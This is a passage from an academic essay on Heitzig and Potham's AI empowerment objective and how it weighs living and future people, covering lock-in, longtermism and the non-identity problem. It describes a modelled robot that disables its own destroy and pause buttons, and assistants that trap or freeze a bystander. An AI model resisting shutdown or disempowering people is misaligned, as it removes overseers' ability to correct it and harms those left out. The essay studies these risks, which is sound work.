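Heitzig and Potham do expect their robot to be careful with irreversible acts. In the case they analyse, a single person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The robot commits itself to act once the person has given the same answer $k$ times in a row, first as an order and then as $k-1$ confirmations. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. The person's capability to get what they want is

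$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\,\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

The numerator covers the case in which all $k$ answers are right, and the large bracket in the denominator is the probability of a restart. For $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and an error rate of 10%, Heitzig and Potham find that the best $k$ is 2, so the robot asks back once. The formula gives a capability of 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once reduces the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. A second question lowers capability because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes.

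Only $\gamma_h$ and $\epsilon$ appear in the formula. The robot therefore asks once whether the order is to repaint a fence or to abolish elections for good. Heitzig and Potham derive the result for a robot with $\gamma_r = 0$, which gives no weight to any later moment. They add a more general reason for delay, which is that obeying an irreversible order takes away the person's chance to change their mind. But they also expect the robot to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. (Information that might arrive later, the source of what economists call quasi-option value, plays no part in the model.)

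This protection weakens as the person's horizon shortens. At an error rate of 10%, the robot stops asking once $\gamma_h$ falls below about 0.94, and a risk of dying before the robot acts has the same effect as a lower $\gamma_h$. If somebody had a 7% chance of dying at each step, the robot would carry out their irreversible order at the first request, however long its effects on other people might last.

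Later people may be unable to remove the AI itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In their numerical example, a person has a baseline of 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables the destroy button unless the chance that the person would use it is negligible. It leaves the pause button working as long as the person would press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. The robot resists destruction because the loss of its help would be permanent. If its objective covers only people now alive, this reasoning includes only their need for the robot. People born later might be better off without it, but the calculation leaves out their interest in a working button of either kind.

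### Whether concern for descendants fills the gap

One reply is that living people care what happens to their children and grandchildren. An AI that empowers the living would then protect later generations indirectly, because the living want it to.

Heitzig and Potham's measure is neutral between goals, so a wish to leave a forest to one's descendants counts no more than a wish to burn it down. The AI has a reason to keep both possibilities open for living people, but that reason can be very weak. Suppose there are 30 ways of using up a resource and 2 ways of preserving it, all equally attainable. Destroying both ways of preserving it lowers the measure by 0.09 bits, and adding three new ways of using it up raises the measure by more than that.

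Discounting also reduces the weight of descendants' goals. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$ per year and $\zeta = 2$, a goal attainable next year adds 0.98 to the sum inside the logarithm, while one attainable in 100 years adds 0.13, less than a seventh as much.

This would change if the AI modeled people's actual goals. As a middle way between their approach and inferring what people want, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over possible goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. The AI would update these weights as it learned more. If it could secure only one of the two goals just described, it would choose the distant one once that goal had more than 88% of the weight. The weight could be that high for people who care a great deal about their descendants. But the AI would then have to judge correctly what people want, which the empowerment approach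 is meant to avoid.

Even an accurate model of people's goals might not protect future people's control. Parents often want their descendants to be safe and prosperous, but some also want them to keep the family's religion or never sell the land, and an AI that serves such wishes has a reason to restrict the descendants' choices. People also care less about those more distant from them. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, contends that a lasting commitment to the far future is unlikely as long as people remain partial to themselves and those near and dear. That partiality may benefit grandchildren, but probably not strangers born in three centuries. Any protection future people did receive would lapse whenever the living changed their minds.

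### The experiment with a bystander

The closest experimental evidence concerns people who are present but left out of the assistant's objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared elsewhere whenever one of them reached theirs. One version of the assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment, estimated as the information that the user's action carries about the user's position three steps later. Another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither version's objective included the bystander. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment over the whole run was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.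 They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

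Yang and colleagues report how often the bystander lost empowerment but not how much it lost on average, and their detailed graphs show layouts chosen because the loss was high. The rates also depend on how they generated the layouts, since every user starts with boxes close by. Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at any single rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moves at random.

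The bystander lost empowerment in several ways. Assistants that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others narrowed a passage and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned to leave it there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. This counts as a loss because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

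To remedy this, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested it on 110 more layouts. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to choose the weights, and that the method requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander can take.

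Future people resemble the bystander most importantly in that their losses do not affect the assistant's score. The trapped bystander is the closest parallel, because nobody on the list gains anything from moving the box. Future people are worse placed in other ways, since they benefit only from what lasts and cannot protest or bargain. The user and the bystander share a small space, so a path cleared for one often helps the other. However, people who do not exist yet can't get in anybody's way, so an AI has no reason to freeze them as the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander. The joint objective would be much harder to apply to future people, because nobody knows how many there will be or what they will be able to do.

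The experiment is also weak evidence about whether a loss of power would be permanent, because each run lasted only 50 steps and most of the assistants could undo what they had done to the boxes. The experiment does show that an assistant will often reduce the power of someone its objective leaves out, even without a hostile aim. Whether such a loss could last for generations depends on what advanced AI makes possible.

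### Why arrangements might come to last

People have always tried to bind their successors through laws and wills, but over long periods they have mostly failed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives three reasons: people die, they cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals after they are gone. He argues that advanced AI could remove all three limits.

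The essay's discussion of institutions draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at every kind of task. A dominant government could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and design all police and military machines to obey that constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident destroyed them all. The enforcing machines would have to keep learning, and their goals might drift, so the government could reload the original AGI from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

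Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in more broadly, as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Their definition includes rulers who could change course but never will. It hardly matters to the people living under such rulers whether they cannot change course or never do.

Longer lives and designed successors could have similar effects. If medicine or the copying of minds let today's people live indefinitely, the same people could stay in power indefinitely. An AI that counts only them would have every reason to help them do so, and the last person it counts might never die. Societies might also learn to choose the preferences of the people and AIs they create. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship would need little surveillance, because its citizens would be designed to approve of it. Asking these citizens whether they were satisfied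 would reveal no problem. A measure of power could still register their loss, since it covers goals they might have had, but only if they were among the people the AI counts.

The essay also describes conditions under which outside shocks would no longer upset such arrangements. Once a civilization has made all the major inventions, no new technology can overturn its existing order. A single dominant power faces no rivals. And if defence is much easier than attack, as MacAskill thinks it may be between star systems, whoever first takes a territory could keep it permanently. Holdings would then be separate, which is the case where the power to bind the future adds most to the power of each living owner.

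None of this has to be available at the start. Rulers who are secure for 10 years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and those 20 years to gain 40 more, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. He is not confident that any of these events will happen. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He presents this as a personal view and does not calculate it.

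The technical part of the argument assumes that designers can give an AI a goal and make it last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) doubts this in a related case, where the United States guarantees that its AI will never help it trample on others. Since AI systems help build their successors, each one would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Steering one system reliably is already difficult, and making the result last over many generations of systems would presumably be harder. The paper also warns that a method that worked could just as well preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

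The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change considerably, and that software can be copied forever but still decays as the world around it changes. He concludes that permanent values would require one power to take over the world, which he thinks unlikely. His examples are evidence against the idea that long life alone makes values stable, but they are weaker evidence against the scheme of Finnveden and colleagues, because no firm or nation has been able to bring back its founders to check on their successors. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might itself cause it.

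Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, also questions the political assumptions. A key premise of Finnveden and colleagues is that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the lasting institution, which Schliesser calls a utopian hope for near world peace. He also objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of fixed values and neglects the institutions that keep a culture diverse. Writing, for example, preserved old ideas but also led to an enormous variety of new ones. The 2025 essay partly answers the first objection, because a single country could lock in its own constitution without anybody's agreement, and this would last if the country later became dominant or could hold its position against the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could let a country make irrevocable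 commitments on its own.

Lock-in can also happen without a plan or a dominant power. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), lock-in of technical and social systems often results less from one technology's superiority than from sunk costs, routines, rules and the need to coordinate with others. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models mathematically how beliefs could get stuck. People learn from an AI that has learned from them, and both treat their own beliefs, repeated back to them, as new evidence. In the model, a group of 100 people and one AI is certain to settle on a confident false belief if each side gives the other's reported beliefs more than a tenth of full weight. The paper acknowledges that other forces pull people and AI away from lock-in, but leaves open how those forces interact with this feedback.

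Kim, Lee and colleagues use the term "AI lock-in" in *Position* for dependence on AI systems, which they argue erodes people's skills and their capacity to manage without the systems. As a safeguard against such dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot assume it might break down at any step, with a probability above $1-\gamma_r$, which is 1% when $\gamma_r = 0.99$. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it. But if the robot counts only the power of people alive today, it has no reason to make sure their grandchildren learn the skills, because a breakdown after all the people it counts have died takes no power away from any of them.

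## Counting future people: when present people's options are sacrificed

The obvious remedy for lock-in is to have the AI count future people too. Living people are then a small minority of those counted and may have to give up options for the rest. The calculations below, again derived from Heitzig and Potham's formulas, show how much they may have to give up, assuming that the AI's choices do not affect who is born.

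### Sixteen generations

Let one representative person stand for each generation, with no discounting and with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1. (The axioms require some discounting, so this is a limiting case.) The present generation has 10 bits of individual power, a free choice among 1,024 goals. Every later generation will have 4 bits, or 16 goals. If the AI cuts the present generation to 1 bit, every later generation will have 5 bits instead. The AI adds up one disempowerment term per generation, so the cut costs

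$$2^{-1}-2^{-10}\approx 0.499$$

and each later generation gains

$$2^{-4}-2^{-5}\approx 0.031$$

It takes at least sixteen later generations to make up for the cut. If a generation lasts 25 years, the AI would reduce living people from 1,024 goals to 2 for the sake of people living over the next 400 years. Taking away their last bit as well, which leaves them one goal, raises the loss to 0.999, and 32 later generations make up for that.

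The number depends on how much power later people have to begin with.

| What each later generation gains | Generations that justify a cut from 10 bits to 1 | Generations that justify a cut from 10 bits to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 bit to 2 bits | 2 | 4 |
| From 4 bits to 5 bits | 16 | 32 |
| From 16 goals to 17 goals | 136 | 272 |
| From 9 bits to 10 bits | 512 | 1,024 |

Inequality aversion protects living people fairly well when their successors are already powerful, but poorly when their successors are not. Even so, any gain to later generations, however small, justifies the cut if enough generations receive it. One additional goal for each generation is enough after 136 generations, or 3,400 years. A stronger aversion to inequality over time increases the number of generations required but doesn't remove the problem. With $\eta = 2$, the original exchange is justified after 86 generations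 instead of 16.

The AI might also repeat the sacrifice. Suppose each generation that drops to 1 bit adds another bit to all generations after it. To maximize its objective, the AI should then sacrifice the next generation, which now has 5 bits, if it has more than 30 successors, the one after that if it has more than 62, and so on. With 10,000 generations to come, ten in a row would live with 1 bit each before another sacrifice no longer improved the objective. Everyone after them would have 14 bits.

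Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may redistribute power between points in time. They doubt that this is clearly undesirable, because the robot does so only when this increases aggregate human power as their metric measures it. That is weak reassurance, since the way the metric adds up power across generations is what produces these results.

### What living people would lose

People with 1 bit of empowerment would not necessarily be hungry or afraid. The measure counts attainable goals and not comfort, so the AI could keep people healthy and well fed while holding back energy, minerals and land for later. It could also refuse to help with experiments that might release a dangerous organism, and block irreversible projects such as flooding a valley or altering the climate. Moderate caution about such changes is a merit.

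The AI would probably block projects one at a time, so living people would never face one large demand that they could debate and reject. A person who loses one of 1,024 goals loses only 0.0014 bits. Suppose every generation starts with 1,024 goals, and each blocked project takes one goal from living people and gives one more to every later generation. With $G$ later generations, the AI keeps blocking projects until later people have $\sqrt{G}$ times as many goals as the living. For 100 later generations, this leaves living people with 186 goals and everybody after them with 1,862. For 10,000, it leaves them with 20 and their successors with 2,028.

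### How far the last bit is safe

Protecting a person's last bit is meant to limit such sacrifices. Heitzig and Potham's proof shows why this limit depends on the number of people involved. If $k+1$ people have 1 bit each, they add $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$ to the disempowerment total. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1, whatever the others gain. The exchange therefore cannot lower the total as long as $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi} \le 1$, or equivalently $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$.

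One of the axioms that lead to this result, called limited trade-off, requires that some losses to one person outweigh any gain to one other person who is equally powerful. It does not cover gains shared by many future people.

| People with 1 bit each who might gain | Smallest $\xi$ that protects one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 36.5 |
| $10^{14}$ | 46.5 |
| $10^{24}$ | 79.7 |
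| No upper limit | none |

The theorem concerns people at one moment. Between generations with one representative person each, the same condition holds with $\xi\eta$ in place of $\xi$, so a designer could raise $\eta$ instead. Much smaller values are enough if later people are already powerful. A $\xi$ of 4.7 protects the last bit against gains to $10^{14}$ people with 10 bits each, because people with that much power have little disempowerment left to remove.

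Very high values of $\xi$ have absurd effects elsewhere. At $\xi = 36.5$, no gain to 310,000 people can offset a half-bit loss to one person who starts at the same level. The protection also goes to whoever has the fewest bits, who may be a future person. To raise one future person from 0 bits to 1, the AI would cut all 8 billion living people from 10 bits to 1. Such cases would always exist, because there will always be infants and very ill people who can do almost nothing.

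A designer therefore cannot make living people safe by raising inequality aversion. A right that lapses once enough people stand to gain is also weaker than the minimal individual rights that Heitzig and Potham appeal to.

### The argument from numbers

Philosophers have debated similar arithmetic under the name of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends the stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. It puts the expected number of future beings at $10^{24}$ or more, because even small probabilities of space settlement or conscious software add enormous numbers. For readers who find this too speculative, it also uses $10^{14}$, or 10 billion people per century for a million years. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the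 same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) expresses it as about 10,000 future people for each person alive.

If 10,000 future people each went from 4 bits to 5, the gain would be 626 times the loss from cutting one living person from 10 bits to 1. With $\rho = 1$ the objective weighs outcomes by their probability, so the AI would cut that person's options for a 1-in-626 chance of achieving that gain. With $10^{24}$ future people, a chance of one in eight trillion would be enough.

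The conflict also arises with smaller numbers. Schmidt and Barrett describe a "medium" longtermism, which looks only a few thousand years ahead because humanity may well not survive much longer. Four thousand years contain 160 generations, ten times as many as the example needs.

A large future matters only if present actions can improve it. Greaves and MacAskill compare such actions with distributing malaria bednets, which saves about 0.025 lives per \$100. If there will be $10^{14}$ future beings, further asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives per \$100 and pandemic preparedness saves 0.02, both fewer than bednets. AI safety work saves 100, but this figure depends on a judgement that \$1 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence is available. On the larger population estimates, all three save far more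 lives per \$100 than bednets, so the case for preferring asteroid detection or pandemic preparedness to bednets depends on possibilities such as life beyond Earth.

The benefit must also last. Suppose the first later generation is sure to receive the extra bit, and the gain then has a 90% chance of surviving from each generation to the next. In expectation, it is worth as much as a certain gain to ten generations, however long humanity exists, which is too little to make the cut worthwhile. The cut becomes worthwhile when the chance of survival exceeds about 94%. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade, but they argue that the world can settle into states that persist for an extremely long time, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligent AI, and that we can influence which state it enters. If they are right, an AI that counts future people would require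 the largest sacrifices from present people when it saw a chance to prevent something permanent.

### Ignorance and tiny probabilities

Critics of longtermism object that we have no idea what will be good for people in the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would not have thought of promoting science. They reply that we can include a catch-all category for possibilities we have not thought of and still act rationally on what we know. They argue that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation when we compare trivial choices, but that an effort to make AI safer is at least more likely to succeed than to backfire. They concede that the numbers are contentious and call the treatment of our ignorance one of the weakest points in their case.

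An AI that preserves options avoids part of this difficulty, because it does not need to know what later people will want. It must still predict what they will be able to do, and it needs a list of possible goals. A list from the Middle Ages would have left out most of what people do today. The AI can be fairly sure that blocking a project takes options away from living people. Its estimate of what later people gain is much less reliable, yet it adds the two together without adjusting for that difference.

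A related worry is fanaticism, the willingness to give up something certain for a minute chance of something enormous. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They cite Beckstead and Thomas, who consider a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the last but with a much larger benefit. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large improvement because of an arbitrarily small drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities are not so tiny for a whole society, since they estimate at least a one-in-100,000 chance that \$1 billion averts an AI catastrophe.

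The power objective is less exposed to this problem in one respect. Each person's term lies between 0 and 1, so no single person can have overwhelming weight, and only a huge number of people can produce huge stakes. A designer could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that any such rule gives strange results near the threshold.

### Objections on behalf of the living

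Many people reject utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being, because it demands too much of us. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen (2020) argues that philosophers have misjudged what it demands. They assumed that it would require us to give to people in extreme poverty, but duties to improve the long-term future seem to override any duty to people who are badly off now.

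The power objective has the same implication in spite of its special concern for those who have least. Raising a living person from 1 bit to 2 reduces total disempowerment by 0.25, and so does raising eight later people from 4 bits to 5. If the same resources can help nine later people, the AI leaves the living person with two goals. (*Care and demandingness* notes that some people take the size of such sacrifices as a reason to discount the future.)

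Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality can require only so much sacrifice, society today is far from that limit. This is plausible for their main examples, charitable budgets and career choices. But it gives little reassurance about an AI that keeps taking present people's options until doing so no longer increases the sum, because such an AI could pass the limit.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument for a duty to favour the far future also has conditions that the AI's objective lacks. Their principle is that one ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest, since even moderate opponents of utilitarianism let high stakes override serious constraints. *Staking our future* rejects the bolder principle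 that high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. The modest principle does not cover the sixteen-generation example, because losing 1,022 of one's 1,024 goals is not a minor sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their view would justify atrocities, because they think that serious constraints are close to absolute and that some other option nearly always achieves a similar long-term good. The power objective ranks outcomes much as they do, but it sets no limits on what one may do to people to bring an outcome about.

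It also matters whether people can refuse the sacrifice. They can refuse to give up what a demanding moral theory requires, but they have no such choice when an AI withholds resources or blocks a project.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues for giving living people special standing. On this account, someone in the distant future has moral status now only as an "expected person", meaning someone sufficiently likely to exist. We care about expected persons only because we care about persons, so their status is lower. If the same resources could either prevent the worst effects of climate change two thousand years from now or feed people who are hungry today, and both interests are equally weighty, the living come first. If the living would gain only trivial benefits, the future people take priority. Floris concludes that this rules out strong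 longtermism but is compatible with a milder form.

How much this would change the AI's behaviour depends on whether many small interests can add up to outweigh a large one, which these examples do not settle. If they can, giving living people extra weight only raises the number of generations needed to trigger the sacrifice. Counting living people double raises it from 16 to 32 in the example. Protecting a living person against gains to 10,000 successors would require counting that person 626 times as much as each successor. Floris also accepts that future people will have full moral status once they are alive. Since the objective scores most of a person's power during that person's life, a designer could accept the argument about present rights and still see no reason to give future people's power less weight.

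### Floors, priorities and caps

A designer could set a floor, a minimum of individual power that the AI must leave to every living person. In the sixteen-generation example, a floor of 5 bits would prevent the fall to 1 bit. But a cut from 10 bits to 5 lowers the AI's objective by only 0.030, slightly less than a single later generation's gain raises it, so the AI would reduce living people to the floor almost at once. The designer should therefore choose a level that would be acceptable for a person's whole life. The designer would also have to specify which options the floor protects, such as moving about freely, getting medical care and taking part in politics, because 32 trivial goals satisfy a 5-bit floor as well as 32 important ones.

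Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI may be unable to satisfy a constraint on long-term power. For example, their rule against declining power permits an action only if the expected future is at least as good as one in which aggregate power stays at its current level forever. If living people have 10 bits of power and no later generation can have more than 5, no action satisfies the rule. The rule can also permit too much. If a generation has 4 bits, the AI might be able to give every later generation 5 by reducing this one to 0. With one step per generation and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the future's total disempowerment would be 4.1, which is below the limit of 6.25, so the rule would allow the sacrifice. A minimum level of power for each living person would prevent it, but that constraint can also be impossible to satisfy, because everyone's power falls as death approaches.

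Under strict priority, the AI would first bring living people as close to the floor as it could, and would consider long-term power only when choosing among actions that did this equally well. This avoids the dead end, because some action would always be available. But some living person will always be below the floor, and one action will nearly always help that person slightly more than the others. The AI would choose that action even if it left every later generation with nothing, so the objective would in effect count only living people again. Floris's argument does not support a priority this strict, because it lets the basic rights of future people override lesser rights of the living.

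Giving future people the same strict protection would create a different problem, because almost anything the AI did might push one of them below the floor. Philosophers who believe in strict constraints face a similar difficulty. According to the *Paper summary* of *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen hold that these philosophers must stay paralysed, change some of their core beliefs or join the effort to improve the long run.

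A cap limits how much one generation has to give up, for example to 1 bit per person. It addresses the numbers directly, because the limit stays the same however many people come later. It has to apply to a whole lifetime, or an AI that decides every day could take a bit every day. It also needs a baseline, such as the power people would have had if the AI had ignored future generations. Without one, the AI could withhold new opportunities and count this as no loss. A cap in bits is also proportional, so it lets the AI take 512 goals from somebody with 1,024 and one goal from somebody with two. The second person would lose all choice, and only a floor prevents that. (Rawls's theory of just savings tries to give a principled answer to how much a generation owes.)

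The main drawback of a cap is that it can forbid sacrifices almost everyone would accept. Suppose a disaster would leave 100 later generations with 0 bits instead of 4, and living people could prevent it by going from 10 bits to 8. On the summed scale, living people would lose 0.003 and later generations would gain about 94, but a cap of 1 bit rules this out. A more defensible rule would combine a floor for living people with a cap on what they give up above it, and lift the cap only when later people would otherwise fall below the same floor. This agrees with Floris's view of basic rights, but it relies heavily on the AI's forecasts. Heitzig and Potham warn that training may produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world. If an AI scores higher by exceeding the cap, a convenient error would be to predict a disaster that isn't coming, so someone other than the AI would have to confirm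 the forecast before the cap was lifted.

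## When the AI's choices determine who will exist

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that the same people will be born whatever the AI does. This is rarely true when an AI plans for a whole society over decades. Its decisions about work, transport or energy affect whom people meet and when they have children, and therefore who is born. People with little control over their lives may then exist only because of the decision that left them with so little, which makes it hard to say whom the AI has wronged. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

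### How a policy changes who is born

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, notes that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell. If our parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, somebody else would have been born. Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, points out that the slightest difference in conditions is enough to change who is conceived. Partridge (1998), in *Should We Seek a Better Future?*, imagines a father who reads out a news item about nuclear waste before coming to bed. The couple almost certainly conceive a different child than they would have without the news.

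Public policies change who will exist on a large scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the European Commission found that the student exchange programme Erasmus may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist without it. The effect grows with each generation, because a different child grows up to have different children. Suppose a policy directly alters one conception in ten in every generation, people pair up at random, and a child is also different if either parent is. The share of people who would have existed without the policy is 90% in the first generation, 48% in the third, 4% in the fifth and 0.1% in the sixth. Even if the policy directly alters only one conception in a hundred, the share drops below 1% in the ninth generation. Parfit expects a complete change after one or two centuries, and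 Partridge reports that the political scientist Thomas Schwartz expects one after six generations.

Parfit's main example is a community that must either deplete certain resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. To restate this for empowerment, suppose that people in the later period have 6 bits of individual power each under depletion, a choice among 64 goals, and 9 bits each under conservation, a choice among 512. By then the two policies have no people in common. (These numbers are illustrative, and the scores below are derived from Heitzig and Potham's formulas for a single moment, with $\xi = 1$.)

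Parfit argues that a life worth living is not worse for someone than never having existed, so depletion is not worse for the people with 6 bits. If bringing people into existence can benefit them, depletion even benefits these people. Schwartz (1979), in *Welfare Judgments and Future Generations*, concludes that the welfare of remote generations cannot justify costly policies on their behalf, since none of our distant descendants would be worse off without those policies. Parfit draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a great lowering of the quality of life must give us some reason not to choose depletion, so something can be bad without being bad for anyone.

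### Rules that protect particular people

A rule that forbids the AI to leave anyone with less power than they would otherwise have had can protect only people who would exist whichever policy the AI chose. Yang and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure their bystander's losses. In the choice between depletion and conservation, no future person would exist under both policies, so an AI that followed the rule could choose either. If the AI's policies altered one conception in ten, the rule would cover about half the people in the third generation and practically nobody in the sixth.

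The safeguard is weaker for power than for well-being. A rule about well-being at least forbids creating people whose lives are so bad that it would have been better for them never to have lived. Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, individual power never goes below zero, and someone who is never born also has zero bits, unless some of their possible goals come about on their own. Creating a person who can do nothing at all therefore does not lower that person's power, so the rule would allow an AI to create a whole population of powerless people.

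The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* lists David Heyd and David Boonin among the philosophers who accept that a choice like depletion wrongs no one. Boonin says we think otherwise because low well-being normally means that somebody has made the person worse off, and we fail to notice that this case is an exception. The encyclopedia replies that people who clearly distinguish low well-being from being made worse off still think depletion is wrong. If a designer accepted Boonin's view, then after about six generations the AI would in effect count only people alive today. It could make a constitution permanent without considering the people who would live under it in the twenty-third century.

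In a 2024 book, Melinda Roberts, who also wrote that encyclopedia entry, tries to keep the concern for particular people. Roberts argues that nobody knows before the choice who will be born, so any possible person has only a tiny chance of existing, whichever option the agents choose. If one possible person, Harry, has a one-in-a-trillion chance under either option, depletion gives Harry an expected 6 trillionths of a bit and conservation gives 9 trillionths. If Harry then comes to exist with 6 bits, we can say that depletion was the worse choice for Harry on the information available at the time.

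This should suit an AI that already averages over uncertain futures. But it works only while the AI doesn't know who will exist, so the protection would weaken as the AI's predictions improved. If the AI could select embryos or predict which people each policy would produce, Harry's chance of existing might be close to 1 under depletion and 0 under conservation, and depletion would again be better for him.

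### Comparing outcomes without asking who is in them

Parfit's own answer is that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one whose people are worse off, whoever they are. He applies this principle to a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She gives the child a bad start in life, but if she waited several years she would have a different child, so her decision isn't worse for the child she has. The principle still explains why she should wait. It also implies that it would have been better if the later child had existed instead of her actual child. Parfit accepts this, but adds that it doesn't make the actual child's existence bad. He thinks the mother should perhaps feel some moral regret, but that a mother who loves her child isn't irrational if, all things considered, she doesn't regret her decision.

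Heitzig and Potham build the same kind of comparison into their objective through an axiom called anonymity, under which aggregate power depends only on how many people have each level of individual power, not on who they are. They state the axiom for a fixed set of humans, but one can extend it to a set that changes with the state of the world. Eight billion people with 6 bits each under depletion then have a total disempowerment of 125 million, and eight billion with 9 bits each under conservation have 15.6 million. Conservation scores 3 bits higher, although it benefits nobody who would have lived under depletion.

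Some people feel that a loss to an identifiable person ought to count for more. Parfit tests this with two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would leave the child with a disability, and treats those who have it. The second tests women before they conceive, and advises those with a different condition to wait two months until it has passed. Each programme means that 1,000 fewer children a year are born with the disability. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 children will have a disability they could have been born without. If it cancels the second, 1,000 children will have the same disability, but they would never have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, because the children in one group are no worse off than those in the other, and reports that more people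 agree than disagree. Anonymity also implies that the programmes are equally worthwhile, so if the disability reduces each child's empowerment by 3 bits, both programmes raise the score by the same amount.

Another way to reach this result is to read "person" as a description. In the girl's case, "her first child" fits whichever child she has first, and that child gets a worse start if the girl doesn't wait. Caspar Hare defends a notion of harm along these lines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes renewed interest in it. An AI's model may contain this reading without anybody having chosen it. If a simulation numbers its future people, then "person 17, born in 2150" appears under both policies, with 6 bits under one and 9 under the other. Many people wrongly assume that the same people will exist whatever we do, and that a choice can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody.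 Tim Mulgan thinks these two mistakes roughly cancel out and are easy to teach, so a society may do best to adopt both.

Parfit had already rejected the reading by description because it only sounds like the familiar principle against harming people. He compares it to praising a general for always being on the winning side. A general can do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles shows any skill. In the same way, an AI could increase the power of "person 17" by helping that person or by making sure that someone else becomes person 17.

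### When the numbers differ

Policies that change how much people can do will usually also change how many people there are. Parfit's principle doesn't cover these cases. He called the wider theory that would cover them Theory X, but he didn't find it.

Under the published formula, with a list of whoever is alive, a person with 9 bits adds 1/512 to total disempowerment and a person with 6 bits adds 1/64. Eight times as many people at 9 bits therefore tie with the original number at 6:

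$$8N \times 2^{-9} = N \times 2^{-6}$$

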